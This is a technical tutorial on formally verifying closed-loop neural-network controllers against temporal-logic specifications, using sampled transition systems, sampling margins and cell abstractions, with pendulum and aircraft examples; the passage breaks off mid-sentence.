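# Verifying neural-network controllers of nonlinear systems against temporal-logic specifications through sampled transition systems

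## The closed loop, the specification and what has to be proved

A neural-network controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system as input, such as a position and a heading, and returns a command, such as a steering angle. The command changes the state, the network takes the new state as input, and the cycle repeats for as long as the system runs. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and the plant together with its controller the closed loop. Verifying a closed loop means proving mathematically that every behaviour it can produce meets a written requirement, called the specification.

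Much of the research concerns aircraft. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its turn advisories in a table that is too big for onboard computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts even a heavily reduced version at more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Designers therefore trained a set of small networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. Another standard case, described in the report of an annual contest between verification programs, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), is an aircraft taxiing at a steady speed. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance from the centre line and the error in heading. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds drones, road vehicles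 and legged robots, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale glider modelled on a winged seed.

Some of these controllers work from camera images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the camera as an additional function between the state and the network, so the basic case is a controller that receives the exact state.

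### The plant and the network

A differential equation describes the plant:

x' = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the input that the controller sets, and x' is the rate at which the state changes. A small example will do for most purposes:

x' = sin x + u, with x between -1 and 1.

One can picture x as the angle, in radians, between a heavily damped inverted pendulum and the vertical. With no input, the pendulum falls away from x = 0. If it starts at x = 0.9, it passes x = 1 after about 0.12 time units.

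The controller is a ReLU network. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero. This last operation is relu(z) = max(z, 0). The output layer usually omits it, since commands may need to be negative. The controller for the pendulum has two units:

N(x) = -2·relu(x) + 2·relu(-x)

For positive x only the first unit is active, and the output is -2x. For negative x only the second is active, and relu(-x) equals -x, so the output is again -2x. The network therefore computes N(x) = -2x everywhere, and the closed loop is x' = sin x - 2x.

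The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. For a fixed set of active units, the network is a chain of affine maps (linear maps plus constants), which is itself affine. The whole network is a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, though there can be a lot of them. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, which allows up to 2^300 patterns of active units, although far fewer occur.

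A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, use one constant for the state and one for the input:

|f(x, u) - f(y, v)| ≤ K_x·|x - y| + K_u·|u - v|

For the pendulum, K_x = 1 because the slope of the sine never exceeds 1, and K_u = 1 because u enters the equation unscaled. The network's own constant is 2, the steepness of its only slope. Every ReLU network has such a constant, given by the steepest of its finitely many slopes, but it can be hard to find. The usual shortcut multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. For this network it gives 1 × 4 = 4 instead of 2, because it doesn't account for the two units never being active together.

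These constants also guarantee that the closed loop has exactly one trajectory from each starting state. With the controller fixed and no disturbance, a claim about all behaviours is therefore a claim about all starting states.

### Runs and temporal logic

To state requirements precisely, computer scientists describe systems as transition systems. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (Liu, 2018) defines a transition system by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that gives the possible next states for each state and action, a set of atomic propositions (basic statements such as "|x| ≤ 1"), and a labelling function that gives the propositions that hold at each state. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each follows from the one before. A traffic light, for example, has three states and, in effect, one run. The state set may be infinite. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building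 Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in discrete time by a region of space, a set of initial states and a function that maps each state to the next. Sampling the pendulum's state at regular intervals turns it into such a system.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for properties of runs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and", "or" and operators about time. Take a run x0, x1, x2 and so on, and formulas φ and ψ. An atomic proposition holds at position i if the labelling function assigns it to the state xi. The temporal operators then work as follows:

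- "φ until ψ" holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j. Example: the robot stays clear of the obstacle until it reaches the goal.
- "Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or at some later position. It abbreviates "true until φ". Example: eventually the aircraft is back on the centre line.
- "Always φ" means that φ holds now and at every later position. It abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Example: always, the two aircraft are at least 500 feet apart.

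A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0, and a system satisfies it if every run from every initial state does. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually, which "until" in everyday English does not always imply. Peper and colleagues use it to require that a wheeled robot in a field of 50 by 40 units stay in bounds and more than 5 units from the centre of an obstacle until it is within 8 units of its goal. A robot that circles safely for ever without getting that close to the goal violates the formula.

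Standard LTL also has a "next" operator, which Liu (2019) omits in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*. This seems right for a physical system, since continuous time has no next instant.

Operators can be nested, and their order matters. "Eventually always |x| ≤ 0.25" requires the state to stay within 0.25 of zero from some moment on. A run that alternates forever between 0.1 and 0.4 satisfies "always eventually |x| ≤ 0.25", because it keeps returning to 0.1, but it does not satisfy "eventually always |x| ≤ 0.25".

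The specification for the pendulum uses both patterns. From every initial state with |x| ≤ 0.9:

always |x| ≤ 1, and eventually always |x| ≤ 0.25.

The first half is a safety requirement, so a finite stretch of a run can show that it has failed. No finite stretch can refute the second half, because the state might still settle later, however long it has stayed outside the band. Nor can one confirm it. Many current tools avoid this difficulty by fixing a horizon. The specifications in *Closing the Loop*, for example, require every trajectory to reach a goal set within a given number of steps and to avoid unsafe states on the way.

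We can prove the specification for the pendulum by hand. If x is positive then sin x < x, so sin x - 2x < -x, and the state falls towards zero at least as fast as 0.9·e^(-t). It enters the band within 1.29 time units and stays there. Negative states behave symmetrically. This makes the pendulum a useful example, because if a method fails to prove the specification, the cause is the method's approximations.

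### Why the network alone does not settle the question

Programs that verify neural networks are now quite powerful, but applying one to the controller alone does not verify the closed loop. Such a program takes a set of inputs and proves a bound on the outputs, which is called open-loop verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contrasts this with the closed-loop task, where the network might, for instance, control a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period. The 2026 contest's taxiing benchmark is open-loop even though the network is a controller. It tests whether the output stays within a band around a simpler, piecewise linear model, without considering the aircraft's motion.

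The pendulum shows why checking the network alone is not enough. On [-1, 1] the network's output lies between -2 and 2. This bound is nearly useless because it allows an output of +2 at x = 0.9, which would throw the pendulum over. A better open-loop property is that the output is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative, so it always pushes the pendulum back towards zero. This property does not guarantee that the push is strong enough, which depends on the plant. N has the property, but so does the weaker controller -0.5x, which lets the pendulum fall. At x = 0.9 gravity contributes 0.78 and this controller only -0.45, so the angle grows and passes 1 after about 0.3 time units.

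For ACAS Xu, a well-known open-loop property of this type requires the network to command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties don't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the system may advise a few seconds later. They analysed the closed loop, generously assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Within a minute or so, their program found near mid-air collisions, which they confirmed on the original networks. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

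Feedback also changes the effect of an error in the network. Suppose a trained network approximates -2x with an error of up to 0.2. In the worst case the pendulum settles at about 0.2 instead of 0, and both halves of the specification still hold. If the error is 0.3, the pendulum can settle at about 0.296, permanently outside the band, although it still never gets near 1. The error threshold is 2·0.25 - sin 0.25, or roughly 0.253. It depends on both the plant and the specification, so it can't be found by studying the network alone. The pendulum's loop damps errors, but Ferlez and Shoukry warn that in general small control errors can compound from one transition to the next, until an approximate controller violates a specification that the original controller met.

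The other shortcut is to simulate the whole loop many times. This tests the right system, but each simulation covers only one of infinitely many starting states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, say that testing alone cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical uses require, and Christensen and colleagues make the same point about aviation certification.

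Bak and Tran measured how much simulation can miss. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, a batch size taken from an earlier evaluation of the system. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was closing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had no collisions. The fastest own aircraft in any of those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the closed-loop analysis found a collision at 964. Uniform random sampling is a weak way to find failures. A guided search would probably do better, but it could not show that no failures remain.

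Lipschitz constants can fill the gaps between simulated runs, but only for a short time. The constants for the pendulum combine to 1 + 1·2 = 3, so two trajectories that start 0.01 apart are at most 0.01·e^3, or about 0.2, apart after one time unit. After two units the bound is about 4, which is wider than the whole state space. The trajectories actually converge and are less than 0.004 apart after one unit, but this can't be deduced from the constants because they measure only how strongly the controller reacts, not in which direction. A finite set of finite simulations, however closely spaced, also cannot cover the unlimited time that "eventually always" concerns.

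### The order of the work

A proof therefore has to cover all starting states at once, include the plant, and say something about runs that never end. One established route does this by replacing the loop with a simpler system that a computer can search exhaustively. It has six steps:

1. Embed the loop in a transition system by observing its state once every sampling period.
2. State the specification in LTL, with enough margin that its truth at the observed instants carries over to the moments in between.
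3. Relate the transition system to a simpler one through a simulation relation, which pairs their states so that the simpler system can match every step of the original.
4. Compute, with guaranteed error bounds, where the network and the plant can take each set of states.
5. Check the specification on the finite model that results.
6. Read the result. A pass carries over to the original loop if the earlier steps were sound. A failure may only mean that the model was too coarse, and no algorithm settles every question of this kind for nonlinear systems.

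The order is not fixed. Peper and colleagues, for instance, translate the specification last, once the finite model is complete.

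## Turning the closed loop into a sampled transition system

The closed loop moves continuously, while a transition system moves in steps. The simplest way to connect them is to record the state at regular intervals and ignore the moments in between. Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020), in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, make this precise with a construction they call the τ-sampled transition system embedding. It takes a plant x' = f(x, u), a controller N, a bounded set X of states and a sampling period τ, and it has three components:

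- The states are all the states in X. Sampling thins out time but not space.
- The labels are input signals of duration τ. Each starting state contributes one, namely everything the controller outputs over the following τ time units.
- A transition leads from x to y with label u exactly when the closed-loop trajectory from x is at y after time τ, and u is the signal that the controller produces along the way.

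For the pendulum with τ = 0.1, the trajectory from x = 1 is at 0.892 after one period and at 0.798 after two, so the transition system has transitions from 1 to 0.892 and from 0.892 to 0.798. The label on the first transition is a signal that starts at -2 and ends at about -1.78. These labels are unrelated to the labelling function of temporal logic, which one has to add before a formula can be true or false of a run.

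### One successor for every state

The definition makes sense only if each state has exactly one trajectory up to time τ. With x' = √|x|, a trajectory starting at 0 can stay there or leave along x(t) = t²/4, so the state 0 would have several successors. With x' = x², the trajectory from 1 reaches infinity at time 1, so the state 1 has no successor if τ ≥ 1.

If the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant that holds for all states, each initial state has only one trajectory, and no trajectory reaches infinity in finite time. Every ReLU network has such a constant, so only the plant needs checking. Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, require a Lipschitz constant only on each bounded region. They also have to assume that every trajectory continues forever, because x' = x² meets this weaker condition but its trajectories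 from positive states reach infinity in finite time.

A transition system is called deterministic if each state has at most one successor for each input. The embedding is deterministic, and the controller allows only one input signal at each state, so the initial state determines the whole run. There are still infinitely many initial states.

### Where the construction came from

The idea comes from research on designing controllers rather than verifying them. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) wanted to replace a differential equation with a symbolic model, in which one symbol stands for many continuous states, so that search algorithms from computer science could choose the inputs. They first built a transition system containing trajectories of every duration, then kept only those of duration τ. There was no controller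 yet, so the labels were all the input signals the plant could accept, and a state could have many successors. Their result assumed a form of stability in which any two trajectories under the same input approach each other.

Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, split each transition label into a control signal and a disturbance signal, which turned the transition system into a two-player game. Zamani and colleagues dropped the stability assumption and allowed only signals that stay constant for the whole sampling period. Ferlez and colleagues borrowed from Zamani's version but put a fixed controller in the loop and let the signal vary during the period.

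### Continuous feedback and sample-and-hold

That difference in the labels changes the physical system. Under continuous feedback, the controller reads the state at every instant, so the pendulum's input is always -2x(t). Under sample-and-hold control, it reads the state once per period and keeps its output constant until the next reading. The difference is easy to overlook because the two transition systems have the same states and their definitions look nearly identical.

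Near x = 0, sin x is close to x, so continuous feedback gives x' = x - 2x = -x, which multiplies the state by e^(-τ) in each period. With sample-and-hold, a period that starts at x0 has the constant input -2·x0. The equation is then x' = x - 2·x0, with solution x(t) = (2 - e^t)·x0, so each period multiplies the state by 2 - e^τ.

| Sampling period τ | Factor per period, continuous feedback | Factor per period, sample-and-hold |
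|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.351 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.368 | -0.718 |
| 1.2 | 0.301 | -1.320 |

Up to ln 2, the held controller brings the pendulum back faster because it keeps pushing as hard as it did at the start of the period. Beyond ln 2 it overshoots, and beyond ln 3, about 1.10, each overshoot is larger than the last and the state moves away from zero, whereas continuous feedback converges for every τ. The formula applies only to small states, but the held controller also fails under the full equation. With τ = 1.2, it takes the pendulum from 0.9 to about -1.22 in one period, which violates the safety half of the specification.

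The sampling period τ affects the pendulum's motion under sample-and-hold but not under continuous feedback. With continuous feedback, τ only determines how often the state is sampled, so the embedding with τ = 0.2 contains every second state of the embedding with τ = 0.1. A proof for the sample-and-hold controller at one period does not carry over to another, and a proof for continuous feedback does not automatically cover the sample-and-hold controller at any period.

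Networks usually run on digital hardware, so sample-and-hold tends to be the more accurate model, apart from small timing fluctuations. Liu considers only sample-and-hold strategies, partly because digital controllers can implement them directly. Sample-and-hold also works under weaker assumptions about the controller, since the plant receives a constant input during each period and the trajectory is unique even if the controller's output jumps between readings.

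Some papers use both conventions. Ferlez and colleagues state their theorem for continuous feedback, but in their experiment they trained a network on 8,400 state-input pairs from a sample-and-hold controller. This mismatch needs an argument, though it is probably harmless when the period is short. From x = 1 with τ = 0.1, the held loop reaches 0.881 instead of 0.892, a gap that a disturbance allowance of 0.02 would cover.

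### Keeping the state inside a bounded set

The set X must be bounded, because otherwise a grid over it would have infinitely many cells and the plant's speed might have no maximum. But trajectories can leave a bounded set. If a trajectory is outside X after time τ, its starting state has no successor and the run stops. LTL formulas apply to infinite runs, so a check that considered only those would skip the runs that leave X, which are the most important to check.

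Ferlez and colleagues avoid this by assuming positive invariance, meaning that every trajectory that starts in X stays in X. Liu instead makes staying in X part of the specification and requires the finite model to record any exit.

The pendulum's state can leave [-1, 1] only by crossing an endpoint, so the interval is positively invariant if the velocity points inwards at both. At x = 1 the velocity is sin 1 - 2, or about -1.16, and by symmetry it is about +1.16 at x = -1, so both point inwards. Under the weaker controller -0.5x, the interval is not positively invariant, because the velocity at x = 1 is about +0.34, which points outwards.

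In higher dimensions, the shape of X matters. Ferlez and colleagues use a pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity, both between -1 and 1. No controller can make that square positively invariant, because at angle 1 with positive velocity, the angle is about to exceed 1 whatever the torque. A suitable set would have to exclude such corners, for example by allowing less outward velocity as the angle approaches its limit.

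A later step of the proof shifts the target of every transition by up to δ, and a shifted target could land outside X even if the original did not. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition, (δ, τ) positive invariance. Call the states of X that lie within δ of its boundary the edge strip. The condition has two parts:

1. Every trajectory that starts in the edge strip is in the rest of X after time τ.
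2. Every trajectory that starts in the rest of X stays there.

Trajectories on a line cannot overtake one another, so the worst starting state is 1 (or -1). With τ = 0.1 again, the pendulum reaches 0.892 from there, so the first part holds for any δ up to just under 0.108. With δ = 0.1, the edge strip consists of the states with |x| > 0.9. The state 0.892 lies outside the strip, and shifting it by 0.1 gives at most 0.992, which is still in X. The second part also holds, because the velocity at 0.9 is about -1.02. With δ = 0.2, the first part fails because 0.892 is within 0.2 of the boundary. Increasing the period to 0.2 makes it hold again, but narrowly, because the pendulum then reaches 0.798, which is just over 0.2 from the boundary.

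### Choosing the sampling period

The last example gives a lower limit on τ. The state has to cross a strip of width δ within one period, so τ must be at least δ divided by the plant's top speed. For the pendulum with δ = 0.1, the actual minimum is about 0.092.

Ferlez and colleagues also impose an upper limit:

τ ≤ μ / (6·K·M)

Here μ is the error allowed in the controller's output, K bounds the controller's Lipschitz constant, and M is the plant's top speed. The state can travel at most M·τ in one period, so the controller's output can change by at most μ/6 in that time. For the paper's two-variable pendulum, this gives periods between 0.0028 and 0.0098.

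The two limits can conflict. The largest δ in their example is 0.87, with a period τ of 0.0098. To cross that strip in time, the state would need a speed of about 89, but the model's equations keep it below 60. The conflict disappears for small δ because τ in their rule shrinks roughly like √δ, so the required speed δ/τ shrinks too. In their later paper, Ferlez and Shoukry treat τ as a free parameter instead of deriving it from such a rule.

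A long period also leaves more behavior unobserved between samples, so the specification needs a wider margin. Zamani and colleagues note that one of the tighter techniques for bounding the reachable set works only with short periods. Under sample-and-hold, a long period can also make the loop unstable, as happens with the pendulum at periods above 1.10.

Making the period as short as possible causes problems once a grid of cells replaces the state space. Suppose one cell is the interval [0.8, 0.9]. With τ = 0.01, the pendulum's dynamics map this interval to about [0.791, 0.890], which still overlaps the cell. The finite model therefore contains a step from the cell to itself, and a run that repeats this step forever, although every real trajectory soon leaves the cell. With τ = 0.2, the interval maps to about [0.644, 0.722], which no longer overlaps the cell, so the false step disappears.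 A shorter period also requires more steps to cover the same time, and each step adds approximation error.

### Verifying a network that acts continuously

Because of this last drawback, a sample-and-hold controller is harder to verify when it reads the state more often, even though engineers generally expect it to work better. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured this effect on the taxiing aircraft and proposed a way around it in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*.

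Their aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second and steers by camera images. An image generator with two extra inputs for variation in the scene replaces the camera, so the generator and the controller together form one seven-layer ReLU network that takes position and heading as inputs. They divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and looked for those from which they could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway.

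With sample-and-hold control, they could do so for 90% of the cells at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. They attribute the decline to approximation error that accumulates at every step, and the distances involved suggest how large that error can be. At 100 Hz, the aircraft rolls 5 centimetres per step, while a cell is more than 15 centimetres wide. If any part of a cell can cross into the next one, the finite model allows a full cell's movement in that step. It can therefore contain runs that drift sideways at 15 metres per second, three times the aircraft's actual speed.

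Their alternative assumes continuous feedback, so no control period dictates the length of a step. Standard reachability programs accept differential equations but not large networks, so the method replaces the network with a simple local model in each cell:

1. Simulate random trajectories from the cell for one time step, and draw a somewhat enlarged box around their start and end points.
2. Fit a linear function to the network's output on that box, and add an uncertainty band wide enough to cover the differences found between the two.
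3. Compute the reachable set of the plant under this linear controller with its band, and add a transition to every cell that the set touches at the end of the step.
4. Check that the reachable set stayed inside the box throughout the step. If it did not, enlarge the box and repeat.

The linear model has to be valid wherever the aircraft may go during the step, but finding that region requires the model. The first and last steps deal with this circularity. Searching the resulting graph gave a guarantee for 84% of the cells, more than with sample-and-hold at 10 or 100 Hz. The reachable set also shrank to a small region around the centre line, which it did not do at the higher fixed rates.

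These figures depend on the uncertainty bands containing the network's output. Two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could neither prove nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. Most of the remaining bands passed, but a few failed by around 5%. Widening all the bands by 10% lowered the result from 84% to 83%. Because most of the bands are unproved, the 83% is closer to a well-supported estimate than to a proof.

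The authors suspected that the queries were hard partly because they compare the output with a function of the input, whereas the verifiers expect separate conditions on each. They planned to submit the queries to the annual verification contest, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among the verifiers that attempted them that year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* explains that the benchmark avoids comparing output with input directly by adding a linear layer to the network. In 2026 the contest introduced a new specification language. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the old one could not express linear arithmetic constraints, the kind these queries need.

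*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) and Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan's *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) had already bounded the network's output inside the differential equation, so the belief of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues (2024) that their study was the first to verify continuously acting network controllers seems too strong. The earlier methods track lower and upper bounds on each state variable through continuous time, and Jafarpour and colleagues applied theirs to examples with up to 200 state variables, far more than a grid can handle. The 2024 study's contribution was to combine continuous feedback with a graph of cells, which supports conclusions about runs of unlimited length.

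Continuous-time and sample-and-hold models both remain in use. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) continues the interval approach in continuous time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) assumes sample-and-hold. It bounds the network's output at each sampling instant, then follows the plant with that output held constant until the next instant.

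## Writing the specification so that samples and cells suffice

A run of the sampled transition system contains the state only once per period. Later, a grid replaces the exact state with the cell that contains it. Both steps discard information that can affect whether the specification holds.

The wheeled robot of Peper and colleagues illustrates the first loss. It drives at speed 5 and its model has a time step of 0.5, so it covers 2.5 units between samples. Suppose two successive samples are both just over 5 units from the centre of the obstacle, as the specification requires. A real robot driving straight from one to the other can come within 4.84 units of the centre, which is inside the forbidden zone, and the samples will not show it. Peper and colleagues define their systems in discrete time, so their specification concerns only the samples.

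The pendulum's cell from 0.24 to 0.28 illustrates the second loss. The proposition |x| ≤ 0.25 is true in a quarter of this cell and false in the rest, so it has no single truth value for the whole cell.

The usual remedy for both is to hold the samples and cells to a slightly stricter specification than the trajectory must satisfy. If the coarse model passes, the real system satisfies the original specification, but some correct systems will fail the stricter check.

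### Temporal logic in continuous time

To define the LTL operators for trajectories, Liu takes their definitions for runs and replaces positions with times. "φ until ψ" then requires ψ to hold at some instant and φ to hold at every earlier instant, and "always |x| ≤ 1" requires the bound to hold at every instant.

"Next" has no such definition. On samples it would mean "one period later", so its truth would depend on the sampling period τ. From x = 1, the pendulum under continuous feedback is at 0.892 after 0.1 time units and at 0.798 after 0.2, so "next |x| ≤ 0.85" is false with τ = 0.1 and true with τ = 0.2, although the motion is the same. Repeating each state of a run a few times before moving on does not change the truth of a formula without "next". *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li, Liu and Ozay, 2015) calls this property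 stutter invariance and considers only such formulas. Peper and colleagues keep "next", which is fine in discrete time, where the samples are the whole behaviour.

A deadline such as "within two seconds" requires a logic with explicit time bounds. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, study how sampling affects formulas in such a logic. They adjust the formula when moving between continuous and discrete time, and they assume that each stretch of constant truth values contains an interval of some fixed minimum length, so that propositions never change too quickly. This is hard to guarantee for a physical system, because a robot whose path just grazes a forbidden zone can enter and leave it in an arbitrarily short time, however slowly it drives.

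*MITL Verification Under Timing Uncertainty* (2022) also avoids dense sampling, but by combining inner and outer bounds on the times at which each proposition holds into bounds for the whole formula. This suits a given signal, but verifying a closed loop would require such bounds for all of its infinitely many trajectories.

### A margin for the time between samples

Fainekos and Pappas (2007) introduced the idea behind the margin in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*. If a signal's samples satisfy a formula robustly and its dynamics meet certain conditions, we can draw conclusions about the continuous signal from the samples alone. Liu builds this robustness into the labelling function. Under the ε-strengthened labelling, a proposition is true at x only if it is true under the original labelling at every state within ε of x. With ε = 0.05, for example, |x| ≤ 0.25 becomes |x| ≤ 0.20.

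The margin is large enough if

ε ≥ (M + δ)·τ / 2

where M is the plant's top speed and δ bounds a disturbance to the velocity. (This δ is not the shift in a transition's target that appears in (δ, τ) positive invariance. A velocity disturbance of size δ that lasts a whole period shifts the target by roughly δ·τ.)

The factor of one half arises because every instant lies within τ/2 of some sample. From half a period before a sample to half a period after it, the state stays within (M + δ)·τ/2 of its sampled value, and hence within ε. A proposition that is true at the sample under the strengthened labelling is therefore true throughout that interval under the original labelling.

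Liu extends this from propositions to formulas by proving, by induction, that a formula that holds at sample i under the strengthened labelling holds throughout the interval of sample i under the original labelling. For "and" and "or" this is immediate. For "always φ", φ holds in every interval from i onwards, and the intervals leave no gaps. For "φ until ψ", suppose ψ holds at sample j and φ at the samples from i to j - 1. Then ψ already holds at the start of interval j, half a period before the sample, and φ holds in all the intervals up to that moment. Although a single instant of ψ is enough to satisfy the formula, ψ needs a margin too, because with a margin on φ alone, nothing would be known about the half period just before sample j.

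Under continuous feedback, the pendulum is fastest at the ends of its range, where M = 2 - sin 1, or about 1.16. With τ = 0.1 and no disturbance, ε is about 0.058, and the specification for the samples becomes:

always |x| ≤ 0.942, and eventually always |x| ≤ 0.192.

Since |x| is at most 0.9·e^(-t), every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 0.9 is inside the smaller band after 1.55 time units, and therefore from the sixteenth period on at the latest. The samples satisfy the strengthened specification, so the pendulum satisfies the original one.

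The choice of M matters a lot. Liu takes the maximum over all states and inputs, which makes sense for controller design, where the input isn't known in advance. For the pendulum, with inputs between -2 and 2, that gives M = 2.84 and ε = 0.142. The safety half of the specification becomes |x| ≤ 0.858, and a start at 0.9 violates it immediately. A shorter period τ can compensate, but a start at 0.9 passes only for τ up to 0.07 with this bound, compared with 0.17 for the tighter one.

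Even with the better bound, a start at x = 1 fails, because 1 is more than 0.942. The trajectory from there is safe, but the strengthened labelling also covers states up to 1.058, which the pendulum never reaches. This failure does no harm, since the positive invariance of [-1, 1] already proves the safety half without any samples. The excess margin is larger for the robot. It can travel 1.25 units in half a period, so the margin keeps its samples at least 6.25 units from the centre of the obstacle, although driving straight between two samples that respect the original limit takes it at most 0.16 units inside that limit.

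The margin can make the check reject a trajectory that satisfies the specification, but only if the trajectory does so with less than 2ε to spare. Liu also proves a converse, that if a trajectory satisfies the formula under the strengthened labelling, its samples satisfy it under the original one. Successive strengthenings add up, so a trajectory with 2ε to spare is certain to pass the check on its samples. Since ε is proportional to τ, reducing τ can make 2ε arbitrarily small, but it requires more steps.

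Other imperfections also add to the margin. In an earlier paper on discrete-time systems, Liu used the strengthened labelling to handle sensor error. If the sensor can be off by 0.01, the labelling needs another 0.01. The error also changes the command, which requires a disturbance allowance of at least L + 1 times the sensor error, where L is the Lipschitz constant of one step.

### Using each cell's own motion

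When the speed varies, a single margin for all states is larger than necessary in the slower ones. The pendulum moves at 1.16 near x = 1 but at only 0.25 near the edge of the target band, where it moves inwards.

Li, Liu and Ozay replace the speed bound with a condition on computed reachable sets. Every state the system can pass through during a step must lie in a box around the centre of the starting cell, with the same size of box for all cells. The cell's label contains only the propositions that are true everywhere in that box. For the pendulum, with cells 0.04 wide, this is worse than Liu's margin. The box must extend about 0.12 from the centre because it has to cover a full period ahead, whereas Liu's margin covers half a period on either side and is 0.078, including half the cell width.

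However, their proof needs the box only to ensure that the propositions in a cell's label stay true throughout the step that starts there. One can therefore drop the box and label each cell with the propositions that hold throughout its own step. For the pendulum, this removes the time margin. Trajectories inside the target band move towards zero, so a cell within |x| ≤ 0.25 at one sample stays within it until the next. A start at x = 1 also passes.

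### Cells that straddle a border

A proposition p can hold throughout a cell or only in part of it, so Peper and colleagues define two predicates. "May p" is true of a cell if at least one state in it satisfies p, and "must p" is true if every state does. They then translate the specification in two steps.

1. Push every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition. "Not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not eventually φ" becomes "always not φ". Negating "until" requires a further operator, "release": "φ release ψ" means that ψ holds up to and including the moment when φ first holds, or forever if φ never does. "Not (φ until ψ)" then becomes "(not φ) release (not ψ)".
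2. Replace each p that has no negation with "must p", and each "not p" with "not may p". The temporal operators stay as they are.

Both replacements make the formula harder to satisfy. Wherever the real state lies in the cell, p is true of it if the cell satisfies "must p" and false of it if the cell satisfies "not may p".

In the pendulum example, [-1, 1] is divided into 50 cells of width 0.04, and the specification with the time margin becomes "always must (|x| ≤ 0.942), and eventually always must (|x| ≤ 0.192)". The first predicate holds in the 46 cells between -0.92 and 0.92, which include all the permitted starting states. The second holds in the 8 cells between -0.16 and 0.16. The cell from 0.16 to 0.20 doesn't count because it contains states on both sides of 0.192. Without the time margin, 12 cells would lie in the band. Whether every run ends up in those 8 cells depends on the transitions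 between cells, which have to be computed separately.

Liu arrives at the same 8 cells by testing only the centre of each cell and adding half the cell width η to the margin:

ε = ((M + δ)·τ + η) / 2

This gives 0.078 and a target of |x| ≤ 0.172 for the centres. The centre at 0.14 passes and the one at 0.18 fails. A single formula is convenient for a uniform grid, but the may and must predicates also work for cells of different sizes and shapes.

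Negated propositions need separate treatment because the strengthened labelling makes propositions true at fewer states, and their negations therefore true at more. Liu solves this by moving negations inwards and replacing each negated proposition with a new one. For example, "not (|x| ≤ 0.25)" becomes |x| > 0.25, which the labelling then strengthens to |x| > 0.308. For cells, "not may p" has the same effect.

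As a side effect, a proposition and its negation can both fail. Samples between 0.192 and 0.308 count as neither inside nor outside the band. A formula such as "always (p or not p)" is true of every real trajectory, but its translation fails as soon as a run enters this range. Simplifying a specification before translating it is therefore worthwhile.

### Recording how a proposition changes during a period

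Margins discard the states near a border. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)*, keep them by recording how each atomic proposition (AP) behaves during each period. There are four patterns:

- A: the proposition holds all the time.
- Z: it holds at the start (time zero) but stops before the end.
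- E: it does not hold at the start but does at the end.
- N: it holds at no time.

With τ = 0.1, the pendulum goes from 0.26 to about 0.235 in the first period. The proposition |x| ≤ 0.25 therefore has pattern E in that period and A in all later ones.

In the finite model, the patterns label the transitions between cells. If the proposition holds everywhere in both the starting and target cells, the only possible pattern is A. If the starting cell straddles the border, the model has to include a separate transition for each possible pattern. For example, the transition from [0.24, 0.28] to [0.20, 0.24] appears twice, once with A and once with E.

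This only works under two assumptions about trajectories:

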